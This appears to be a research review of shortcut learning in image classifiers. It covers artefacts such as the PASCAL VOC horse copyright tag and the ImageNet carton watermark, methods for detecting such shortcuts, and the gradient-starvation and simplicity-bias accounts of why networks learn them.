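# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and whether a network can learn that an artefact marks unreliable images

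## What an artefact can tell a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than written rules. A network can therefore label cats correctly by relying on something that merely tends to accompany them in the training photographs, such as a watermark or a caption. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and most of the literature on it concerns marks that stand in for a class. But a mark can also accompany wrong labels, and whether a network can learn that the mark goes with unreliable labels is a less familiar question.

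### Training a classifier

A network that sorts images into ten classes outputs ten scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all ten exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Training needs a measure of error, usually cross-entropy. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, write it as −Σ t_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability for class i and t_i is 1 for the class named in the label and 0 for every other class. The loss on a photograph is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to its label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01, so a confident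 mistake produces a large loss.

Gradient descent then lowers the average loss in small steps. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), describes the standard procedure. The training program draws a small random batch of photographs, averages their losses and calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that would raise that average fastest. It moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction and draws the next batch. The only data used in the calculation are the pixels and labels, so a wrong label changes the parameters by the same formula as a right one.

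### Shortcuts, and where the name comes from

The idea of shortcut learning is older than neural networks. In the early twentieth century a horse named Hans appeared to understand spoken questions, until an investigation showed that he was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face. Researchers in later fields described the same problem under other names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought these cases together under one term. One of its examples came by personal communication from a researcher whose rats, despite their poor colour vision, had seemed to tell colours apart in a maze because they could smell the paint.

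Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and the ordinary test set but fails on an out-of-distribution test. Developers normally split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set, so both come from the same distribution, with the same cameras, places and labelling habits. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ in some systematic way. To demonstrate a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network could classify the training pictures equally well by location or by shape. It did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned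 location instead of shape.

Shape is here what researchers call a core feature, a property of the object that still predicts the label when circumstances change. Location is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. An artefact is a visible or measurable trace in an image that is not part of the object to be classified, such as a smudge, a ruler or a hospital stamp. Artefacts can easily serve as spurious features, but not every spurious feature is an artefact. Grass behind a cow, for example, can be a spurious feature, but it is part of the cow's usual surroundings and not an artefact.

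*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt and partner institutes, classifies misleading correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as the one between cows and grass. Others arise only from data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. An attacker can also plant a correlation, using a mark called a trigger.

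Calling a correlation spurious involves a judgement. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) treats a feature as core to a class if it is always part of the object's definition, so a dog's limbs count but a vase that often stands near the object does not. This test fails when two people define the task differently. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers used the word "spurious". In 44% of them a correlation was spurious because it would not generalise to new data, and in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task. Only 4% relied on the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone and usually reflects what the developer intended. The developer's intention is seldom in doubt for a smudge on a lens, which is one reason artefacts make convenient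 test cases.

### Two smudges

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs in ten classes, and 100 of the photographs have a smudge in one corner. The other 900 are clean, correctly labelled and evenly spread over the classes.

In the first version of the story, 90 of the smudged photographs carry the label "cat" and the remaining ten are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Perhaps one photographer had a dirty lens and a great many cats. Entropy measures how uncertain the label remains for somebody who knows only that the picture has a smudge. It is −Σ p ln p over the ten labels, which comes to

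−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln (0.1/9) ≈ 0.54 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The figure is also the lowest average cross-entropy that any rule can reach on these photographs if it uses the smudge and nothing else. The smudge predicts the class.

A classifier that answered "cat" to every smudged picture and classified every clean one correctly would score 99% on this training set but 0% on smudged dogs. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature that the classifier handles worst. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the corresponding loss as the highest average loss of any group.

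In the second version, the 100 smudged photographs have labels drawn at random from the ten classes. The entropy of the label given the smudge is now ln 10, about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten labels. The smudge no longer points to any one class, but it does identify the photographs whose labels are worthless.

However, the figure of 2.30 alone is not enough to establish this, because a harmless smudge on ten correctly labelled photographs of each class would produce the same number. The two cases can be distinguished only if the calculation also includes the object.

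| The 100 smudged photographs | Label entropy given the smudge | Label entropy given the smudge and a clear view of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cats and 10 others, labels correct | 0.54 nats | 0 |
| 10 of each class, labels correct | 2.30 nats | 0 |
| Labels drawn at random | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |

When smudged images have random labels, a plainly visible cat with a smudge is labelled "cat" one time in ten, while one without a smudge is always labelled "cat". The information about reliability is therefore in how the smudge changes the relation between object and label. To use it, a network has to combine the smudge with the object, which it doesn't have to do with the cat smudge.

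Published definitions disagree on this case. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, counts an attribute as a data artefact if some label is more or less frequent where the attribute is present than it is overall. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow verbal instructions, similarly requires a statistical dependence between the visual cue and the task. If the ten classes are balanced, a smudge with random labels meets neither condition, since every label makes up a tenth of the smudged photographs and a tenth of the whole set. A search for marks that are more common in one class than in another would therefore miss it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), on the choice of optimisation algorithms, calls a feature spurious if during training it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature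 supplies, and in deployment adds none. The smudge with random labels does meet this definition.

A mark can also hide the object. If the smudge covers the cat's head, the label may be correct, but the visible pixels may not be enough to infer it. A network that becomes unsure on smudged pictures could therefore be short of evidence, without having learned anything about how reliable the labels are. One test is to train a second network on pictures with the same smudges and correct labels. If the uncertainty comes from hidden objects, it should appear in the second network too.

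### Wrong labels and what networks do with them

Label noise means wrong labels in training data. In their survey, Song and colleagues cite estimates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets. They sort the noise by what the errors depend on. Under random noise, which they call symmetric, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Under class-dependent noise, some confusions are more likely than others, so "dog" becomes "cat" more often than "fish". In both cases, photographs of the same class are equally likely to be mislabelled. Under feature-dependent noise, the risk also varies with the image itself. The survey reports that most methods up to 2020 addressed only the first two kinds, because feature-dependent noise is harder to model.

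The smudge with random labels is a pure case of feature-dependent noise. About 90 of the 100 labels are wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten, so the dataset has a noise rate of 9%. Scattering 90 wrong labels at random over the 1,000 photographs would give the same rate, but no visible property of a picture would then show which labels were wrong. Thulasidasan and colleagues, who call the feature-dependent kind structured noise, expect it wherever labelling has a systematic weakness. Their examples include annotators who lack the necessary expertise and automatic tagging systems that perform badly on low-quality photographs.

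Ordinary cross-entropy training on such data favours lower confidence on smudged pictures, even with no special provision for uncertainty. Suppose a network has learned the ten classes well from the clean pictures and ignores the smudge. It assigns 0.99 to the object's real class and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other nine. Its average loss on the smudged pictures is about 6.1, because nine in ten of their labels differ from its prediction. If it instead assigned 0.1 to every class whenever the smudge was present, that loss would fall to 2.30.

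Memorising the labels is an even simpler way for a network to reduce its training loss. A large network can fit individual training labels, including random ones, without learning any rule that applies to new images. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted entire training sets at any proportion of corrupted labels and then generalised poorly. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a more formal definition, in which a network has memorised the noisy labels of a group of nearly identical images when its output reproduces the frequencies of those labels. Once a network has fitted all 100 random labels on the smudged photographs one by one, its training loss on those photographs is near zero. Learning that the smudge marks bad labels cannot then reduce the loss any further, and the network's outputs on new smudged pictures may not reflect that connection.

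### Declining to answer, and learning less

A classifier abstains when it declines to choose any of the real classes. The older method trains the network as usual, then makes it abstain whenever its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Thulasidasan and colleagues gave the network an abstention class, an extra output that it can use during training at a penalty. They called this network a deep abstaining classifier (DAC) and tried it on smudged photographs with random labels. The natural comparison is a plain network, which has the same architecture but is trained with ordinary cross-entropy and no abstention class.

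Coverage is the share of images on which a classifier gives an answer. It has to accompany any accuracy figure, because a classifier that answers only on the easiest images will look excellent. Abstention recall and abstention precision measure how closely abstentions match the presence of an artefact. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images have a smudge and that the classifier abstains on 120, of which 90 are smudged. Its coverage is 88%. Its abstention recall, the share of smudged images on which it abstained, is 90%. Its abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were on smudged images, is 75%. Recall alone would be a poor guide, since a classifier that abstained on every image would score 100%.

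All these figures describe how a trained network treats new pictures. Saying that a network "flags" marked images can mean that it declines to answer when shown a smudged test photograph. It can also mean that the network learned less from smudged photographs than from clean ones during training, so that their labels had less influence on how it classifies everything else. Researchers can easily check the first claim by counting refusals on test pictures with and without the smudge. To check the second, they have to change the training labels of the marked images and measure how much the network's answers on unmarked images change.

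Neither property guarantees the other. A network might reject every smudged test picture even though training on the random labels had made it worse at recognising clean cats. Another might still recognise clean cats well, because what it learned from the bad labels affects its output only when a smudge is present, but have no way to decline to answer. Rejection is the useful property for a hospital that wants doubtful scans passed to a doctor. Someone who must train on a large collection of uneven quality, and cannot check it by hand, benefits more from a network on which the labels of marked images have little influence.

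## Copyright tags on horse photographs, and how explanations find such marks

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in twenty classes that researchers used for years as a benchmark for image classifiers. About a fifth of the photographs in the "horse" class have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left because they came from the same horse-themed picture website. Researchers didn't notice the tag for almost a decade. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that relied on the tag to recognise horses, and proposes a way to search for such marks.

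### The horse tag

The classifier was a Fisher vector classifier rather than a neural network. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that measures edge patterns in many small patches of a picture, summarises them as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues took a neural network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC.

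The Fisher vector classifier and the network did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, however, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". Across the wider test set, the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

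Test accuracy had not revealed the fault because the tag was in the test photographs too, so relying on it raised the score. Averaged over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector classifier scored 12 points below the network, but it nearly matched the network on a few classes, including "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network was unaffected. First, the Fisher vector classifier divides each picture into regions and describes each one separately, so it can easily use a mark that always appears in the same corner. Second, the network had learned what horses look like from ImageNet, where the horse pictures did not carry this tag. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately, for instance by training the same network on PASCAL VOC alone. The case shows that a shortcut can go unnoticed through years of benchmarking, but it is weaker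 evidence about neural networks in particular.

### Spectral relevance analysis

The tag first came to light through saliency maps, which are pictures of which pixels most influenced a classifier's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed theirs by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score for a class and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. If the score is 6 and one of two neurons contributed twice as much as the other, they receive 4 and 2. In general, neuron i receives

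R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, and R_j is the amount that neuron j has already received. Repeating the division down to the input gives each pixel a share, and the shares add up to the original score. In the network's maps the horse and rider had the largest shares. In the Fisher vector classifier's maps it was the corner with the tag.

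Reading saliency maps one at a time is slow, and a person may never open the revealing one. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups the maps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. The analyst takes one class at a time and computes a saliency map for every picture in it. The program then shrinks the maps to the same small size (20 by 20 in this study) and links each one to those most similar to it.

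The next step is spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside them and few links between them. Let W be the matrix that records which maps are linked, and D the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The program calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W, or of a normalised version of it. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump, called the eigengap. A person then looks at the pictures and maps in each group and identifies what they have in common.

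Clustering the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for the class "horse" produced four groups. In one group the classifier relied on a horse and rider, in another on the wooden hurdles of show jumping, and in the other two on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one and wide photographs in the other. Clustering the photographs instead did not produce these groups. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs look alike, but it dominates the saliency maps of a classifier that depends on it.

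The researchers already knew about the tag from reading maps by hand, so finding it again only served as a check on the method. The neural network's maps for the class "aeroplane" were a better test. Among them, SpRAy isolated a group with high values along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the preparation software had filled the missing strips by copying the outermost pixels of each photograph. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Earlier manual inspection of the maps for all twenty classes had missed this.

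Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the network used the strips by filling them differently. Random noise reduced the aeroplane score most, while a uniform sky blue reduced it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, but nobody had intended it to use them at all. The artefact came from the developers' own software, not from photographers.

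### Searching all of ImageNet

The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and many networks for other purposes start from a network trained on it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes for harmful spurious features. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough by itself to make the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture.

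They worked with the last layer of a network, where the score for class k is a weighted sum of neuron outputs, Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k. For each class they collected the weighted outputs w_kj φ_j(x) over all its training photographs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. They could then write the score as a constant plus one contribution from each direction. Some directions correspond to a subgroup of the training photographs. For example, 15% of the hummingbird photographs show a bird feeder, and one direction for "hummingbird" responded to the feeder.

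To find out whether such a direction was harmful, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered its pixels to increase that one contribution. For the bird feeder, this produced what looked like a feeder with no bird, which the network confidently classified as a hummingbird. This step requires a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the altered image is meaningless noise. A person then examined ten directions per class, each with its synthetic image, five training photographs and their saliency maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person checked the results, which left 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

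Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object itself. They searched the nine million pictures in OpenImages, added some from Flickr, and found images that four different networks misclassified: feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The networks even classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. The ordinary test set would not reveal such errors, since it has few pictures of a feeder alone. Most of these features are parts of the scene rather than artefacts, but the same search can be used for artefacts.

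The researchers built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each. They score a network by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a genuine picture of the class receives a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the spurious feature. A network that did not depend on the feature should reach 1. The robust network used in the search scored 0.630. Three ordinary networks trained only on the 1,000 classes scored between 0.803 and 0.882, and four first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes scored between 0.893 and 0.921. These scores are useful for comparing networks, but they do not estimate how often a bird feeder causes an error, because a photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified it.

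What the search found also depended on which directions people examined. *Salient ImageNet* had earlier reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes under looser criteria, but had not found the bird feeder. It examined the five most influential single neurons for each class, and for "hummingbird" these mostly responded to similar photographs.

### The watermark on cartons

ImageNet contains an artefact much like the horse tag. Many training photographs in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that none of the carton pictures in the validation set has this watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 48% of those pictures correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. The missing watermark lowered the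 score for cartons, whereas the horse tag raised the score for horses because it also appeared in PASCAL VOC's test pictures. The low carton score was a clue to the shortcut, but it was easy to overlook among the scores for a thousand classes.

Li and colleagues present the watermark as their discovery, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier study that had used SpRAy to find the same shortcut in VGG16, another network trained on ImageNet. SpRAy had therefore found such a mark outside the benchmark its inventors used to demonstrate it.

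To measure the effect, Li and colleagues placed a transparent watermark on every picture in the ImageNet validation set. It repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", so its content differs from the original watermarks. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across all the models compared, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. Larger models and models with more training data tended to lose less. The smallest overall loss was 3.1 points, in a model first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 18 points.

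Images misclassified as cartons probably explain only part of the fall in overall accuracy, because the average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. A watermark across the centre can hide part of the object, and the network may have learned to associate other classes with Chinese writing.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested the last of these possibilities on 20 networks. They inserted random strings of seven symbols into 998 ImageNet photographs, using Chinese characters in one version and Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits in the others. For every class, they measured how reliably the network's score separated marked pictures from unmarked ones. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other symbols, and the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters and digits mainly affected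 classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", for which writing is a reasonable clue. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Every string had the same number of symbols and the same font size, so the difference between scripts cannot be explained by the strings covering objects in the pictures.

### When the inspector does not know what to look for

In all these cases, somebody recognised a mark after a map or a group of pictures had drawn attention to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help a person who has no particular mark in mind. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur) to every training picture of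 one class. For example, in the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the tag appeared on every picture of a child before puberty.

The researchers compared these networks with ones that did not depend on any of the planted features. They tested four kinds of saliency map, concept activation (which measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user supplies), and a method for listing the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

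Saliency maps worked fairly well when the inspector knew about the tag and looked at a picture that contained it. For hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps of healthy networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on it. All the saliency methods and concept activation had trouble with the blur, even when the inspector knew about it.

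To represent an unknown mark, Adebayo and colleagues used pictures without the mark and compared the maps of networks that relied on it with those of healthy networks. They conclude that the maps give no warning, but three of the four methods had similarities between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. The difference would still be of little use in practice, because the maps cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture and an inspector rarely has a healthy copy of the network to compare.

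A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, gives more direct evidence. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier with or without explanations and said whether they would recommend it for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Healthy network, no warning given | Dependent network, no warning given | Dependent network, warning given |
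|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Saliency maps and concept activation made people somewhat more cautious about the network that depended on the artefact, but only participants who had both concept activation and a warning rejected it.

SpRAy was not among the methods tested, and it avoids part of the difficulty because it processes every picture in a class instead of the few an inspector chooses. It still needs pictures that contain the mark and a person who can see that a group of maps is odd. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown correlations. It proposes a score for comparing any two types of explanation on that task.

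### Inserting and removing the mark

An inspector who suspects a particular mark can check it more directly than with a saliency map, by adding the mark to pictures that lack it, or removing it from pictures that have it, and measuring how the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to determine which of their networks depended on a planted feature. They took pictures that a network had not assigned to the marked class, added the mark and measured the fraction that moved into that class. If 900 of 1,000 hand X-rays change to "before puberty" when they receive the hospital tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network dependent if its score exceeded 0.85, and healthy if its scores for all classes and all three marks were below 0.1. The check can therefore identify false alarms, because a healthy network will keep its answer when the tag is added or removed, even if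 its saliency map highlights the tag.

However, an edit can change more than the inspector intends. A large watermark hides part of the object, and erasing a tag may leave a visible patch. The inspector therefore has to compare the change in output with the change that a similar but irrelevant edit would cause. Bykov and colleagues did this by inserting text in several scripts, and the different fillings for the aeroplane pictures served the same purpose.

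The score also has to suit the suspected rule. Counting pictures that move into one class would detect the horse tag, but it would miss a smudge that appears with random labels, because the smudge doesn't predict any class. The inspector would have to compare abstentions or confidence instead to detect that kind of mark.

### What newer detection methods need to know

Researchers can test a feature by inserting or removing it only if they already suspect it. Several recent methods try to find suspect features automatically, but they face a theoretical limit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), citing earlier work, explains that two causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. No program can tell which account is right without further information, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it.

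Some explanation methods still rely on the user to name parts of the picture. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) imitated the PASCAL VOC case by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs in a training set of horses and zebras. The program looked for parts of each picture that would change the classifier's answer if altered, and counted how often each type of part did so. The watermark stood out even though it was in only 5% of the training pictures, but the researchers had told the program to look for watermarks.

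*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also trained networks on horses and zebras, and varied the share of pictures with a watermark. It divided the pictures into twelve chosen segments, one of them the watermark, and ranked the segments by average saliency. When 25% of pictures had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, while accuracy had changed by only 3.6%. Saliency can therefore reveal a shortcut when accuracy has changed little, provided the mark is one of the chosen segments.

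Other methods use the location of the object. Vision transformers are networks that divide a picture into small patches called tokens, so researchers can remove one token at a time and see which removals affect the prediction most. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) did this on ImageNet and treated important tokens outside the box around the object as signs of a spurious correlation. This method can find a mark that nobody has named in advance. It would easily find a tag in the corner, but it could miss the carton watermark, which lies across the middle of the picture and can fall inside the box. The study also found that networks of the same design differed considerably in how much they relied on spurious features, depending on how they had been trained.

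*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a comparison dataset instead of the box. Its method searches a vision transformer for concepts that contribute to a class but rarely appear with it in unbiased pictures. Without human labelling, the method linked graffiti to "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird", two of the pairs Neuhaus and colleagues had reported. This agreement with known cases is encouraging, but it gives no estimate of how many unknown ones the method misses.

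*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the boldest claim, that its method outperformed the alternatives on five datasets without prior knowledge of the spurious feature. The method generates altered pictures that change the network's answer, asks a teacher for feedback on them and uses the feedback to correct the network. The teacher must still recognise which alterations are irrelevant to the class, but judging an alteration on the screen is easier than guessing it beforehand. This difference is similar to the one between the warned and unwarned participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reimplemented a range of correction methods and compared them on small datasets with strong spurious correlations. It notes that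 some of the recent explanation-based methods had not yet had a comprehensive independent test.

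## Waterbirds on land: why training favours the easier feature

A classifier can correctly label a tagged horse photograph by using either the tag or the horse. Detection methods can show which one a trained classifier uses, but not why it learned to use that one. Researchers often study that question with Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background of a photograph usually matches the kind of bird.

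### The benchmark

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. The background is therefore a spurious feature, though not an artefact.

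The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Given the 95% rule, the other groups must have roughly the sizes in this table.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,490 |

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs and fine-tuned it on these images with standard training. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was only 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

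After 300 passes through the training data, the network classified every training image correctly, including the rare waterbirds on land. After a single pass, the same kind of network was right, in its worst group, on 7.1% of the training images and 6.7% of the test images. So the network fitted the typical images first and the exceptions later, and only part of what it learned from the exceptions carried over to new images.

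### Where the gradient comes from

A small example shows how this can happen. Take 100 images with the label y = +1 for a waterbird and y = −1 for a landbird. The core feature c, the bird itself, equals y in all 100. The background b equals y in 95 images and −y in the other five. The classifier calculates a score

s = w_c c + w_b b

and assigns the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−ys)). With cross-entropy, a training step raises w_c in proportion to the sum of 1 − p over all images. The quantity 1 − p is how strongly each image pulls on the core feature.

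Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every image. Each of the 100 images contributes 0.5 to the pull on the bird's weight, for a total of 50. The pull on the background's weight, w_b, is 95 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 45, because the five exceptions pull the other way. With these numbers, the model would learn the bird slightly faster. It learns the background faster only if the background is easier to detect, for example because it fills most of the picture. Suppose the background's signal is three times as large, so that b is 3 or −3. The pull on w_b is then 135, and each unit of w_b also changes the score three times as much, so the background's part of the score grows at a rate of 405, against 50 for the bird.

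Now suppose that training has fitted the background and w_c is still close to zero. The loss is lowest when the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label the background suggests, since that is how often the background is right. The 95 typical images now pull on the core feature with 0.05 each and the five exceptions with 0.95 each:

95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 + 4.75 = 9.5.

The total has fallen from 50 to 9.5, and half of it comes from five images.

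If the classifier had only these two weights, the shortcut would be temporary. The bird is the only feature that matches all 100 labels, and a pull of 9.5 would raise its weight until it outweighed the background. But a large network can also memorise the five exceptions from details such as a twig unique to one picture. Their pull then disappears, and they no longer limit how heavily the network relies on the background. Once the network's confidence on the typical images reaches 0.99, the combined pull of those images on the bird feature is 0.95. At 0.999 it is less than 0.1, and the network has almost stopped learning about birds.

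A network that used only the background and memorised the exceptions would misclassify nearly all new waterbirds on land. The real network did better, with worst-group accuracy rising from 6.7% to 60.0% as training continued, so it evidently also learned something general about birds from the exceptions.

### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

The loss of pull on the core feature is an instance of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for features that differ in frequency, where the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of the rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general account. They treat a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters and split the training data into independent directions, which they call features. Each feature has a strength s, which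 measures how much it affects the network's outputs, and the trained network has a response z to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature 2. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy in a two-class task when two features overlap slightly in the training images and differ in strength. The square corresponds to the ninefold advantage that a threefold signal gave the background in the example.

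Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the common penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. It adds (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² to the loss, where ŷ is the list of the network's scores on the training images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the theory, this removes the influence that images have on one another through shared features, and every image ends up with the same pull, so typical images continue to count as much as exceptions.

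Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on the task of telling blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of its roughly 162,000 training images show blond men. A variant of the method with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. The method raised accuracy on the test images from 23.7% to 68.4%. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both the ordinary network and the new one scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. The new network had also learned the digit shapes. The researchers tuned its settings on the test conditions, which a developer facing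 an unknown shortcut could not do.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) explain shortcuts by how complex a decision boundary each feature requires. They measure a feature's complexity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from it. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one in which the classes alternate in several bands. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find the boundary with fewer pieces.

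In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy by using the digits alone. Randomly replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs had no effect. The photographs were also a good guide to the class, since one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

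Another experiment resembles the example of the 100 images. A simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while several more complex features could each predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy on test data. Networks trained with it did not use the complex ones and reached about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the training examples that the simple feature could not predict, but without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

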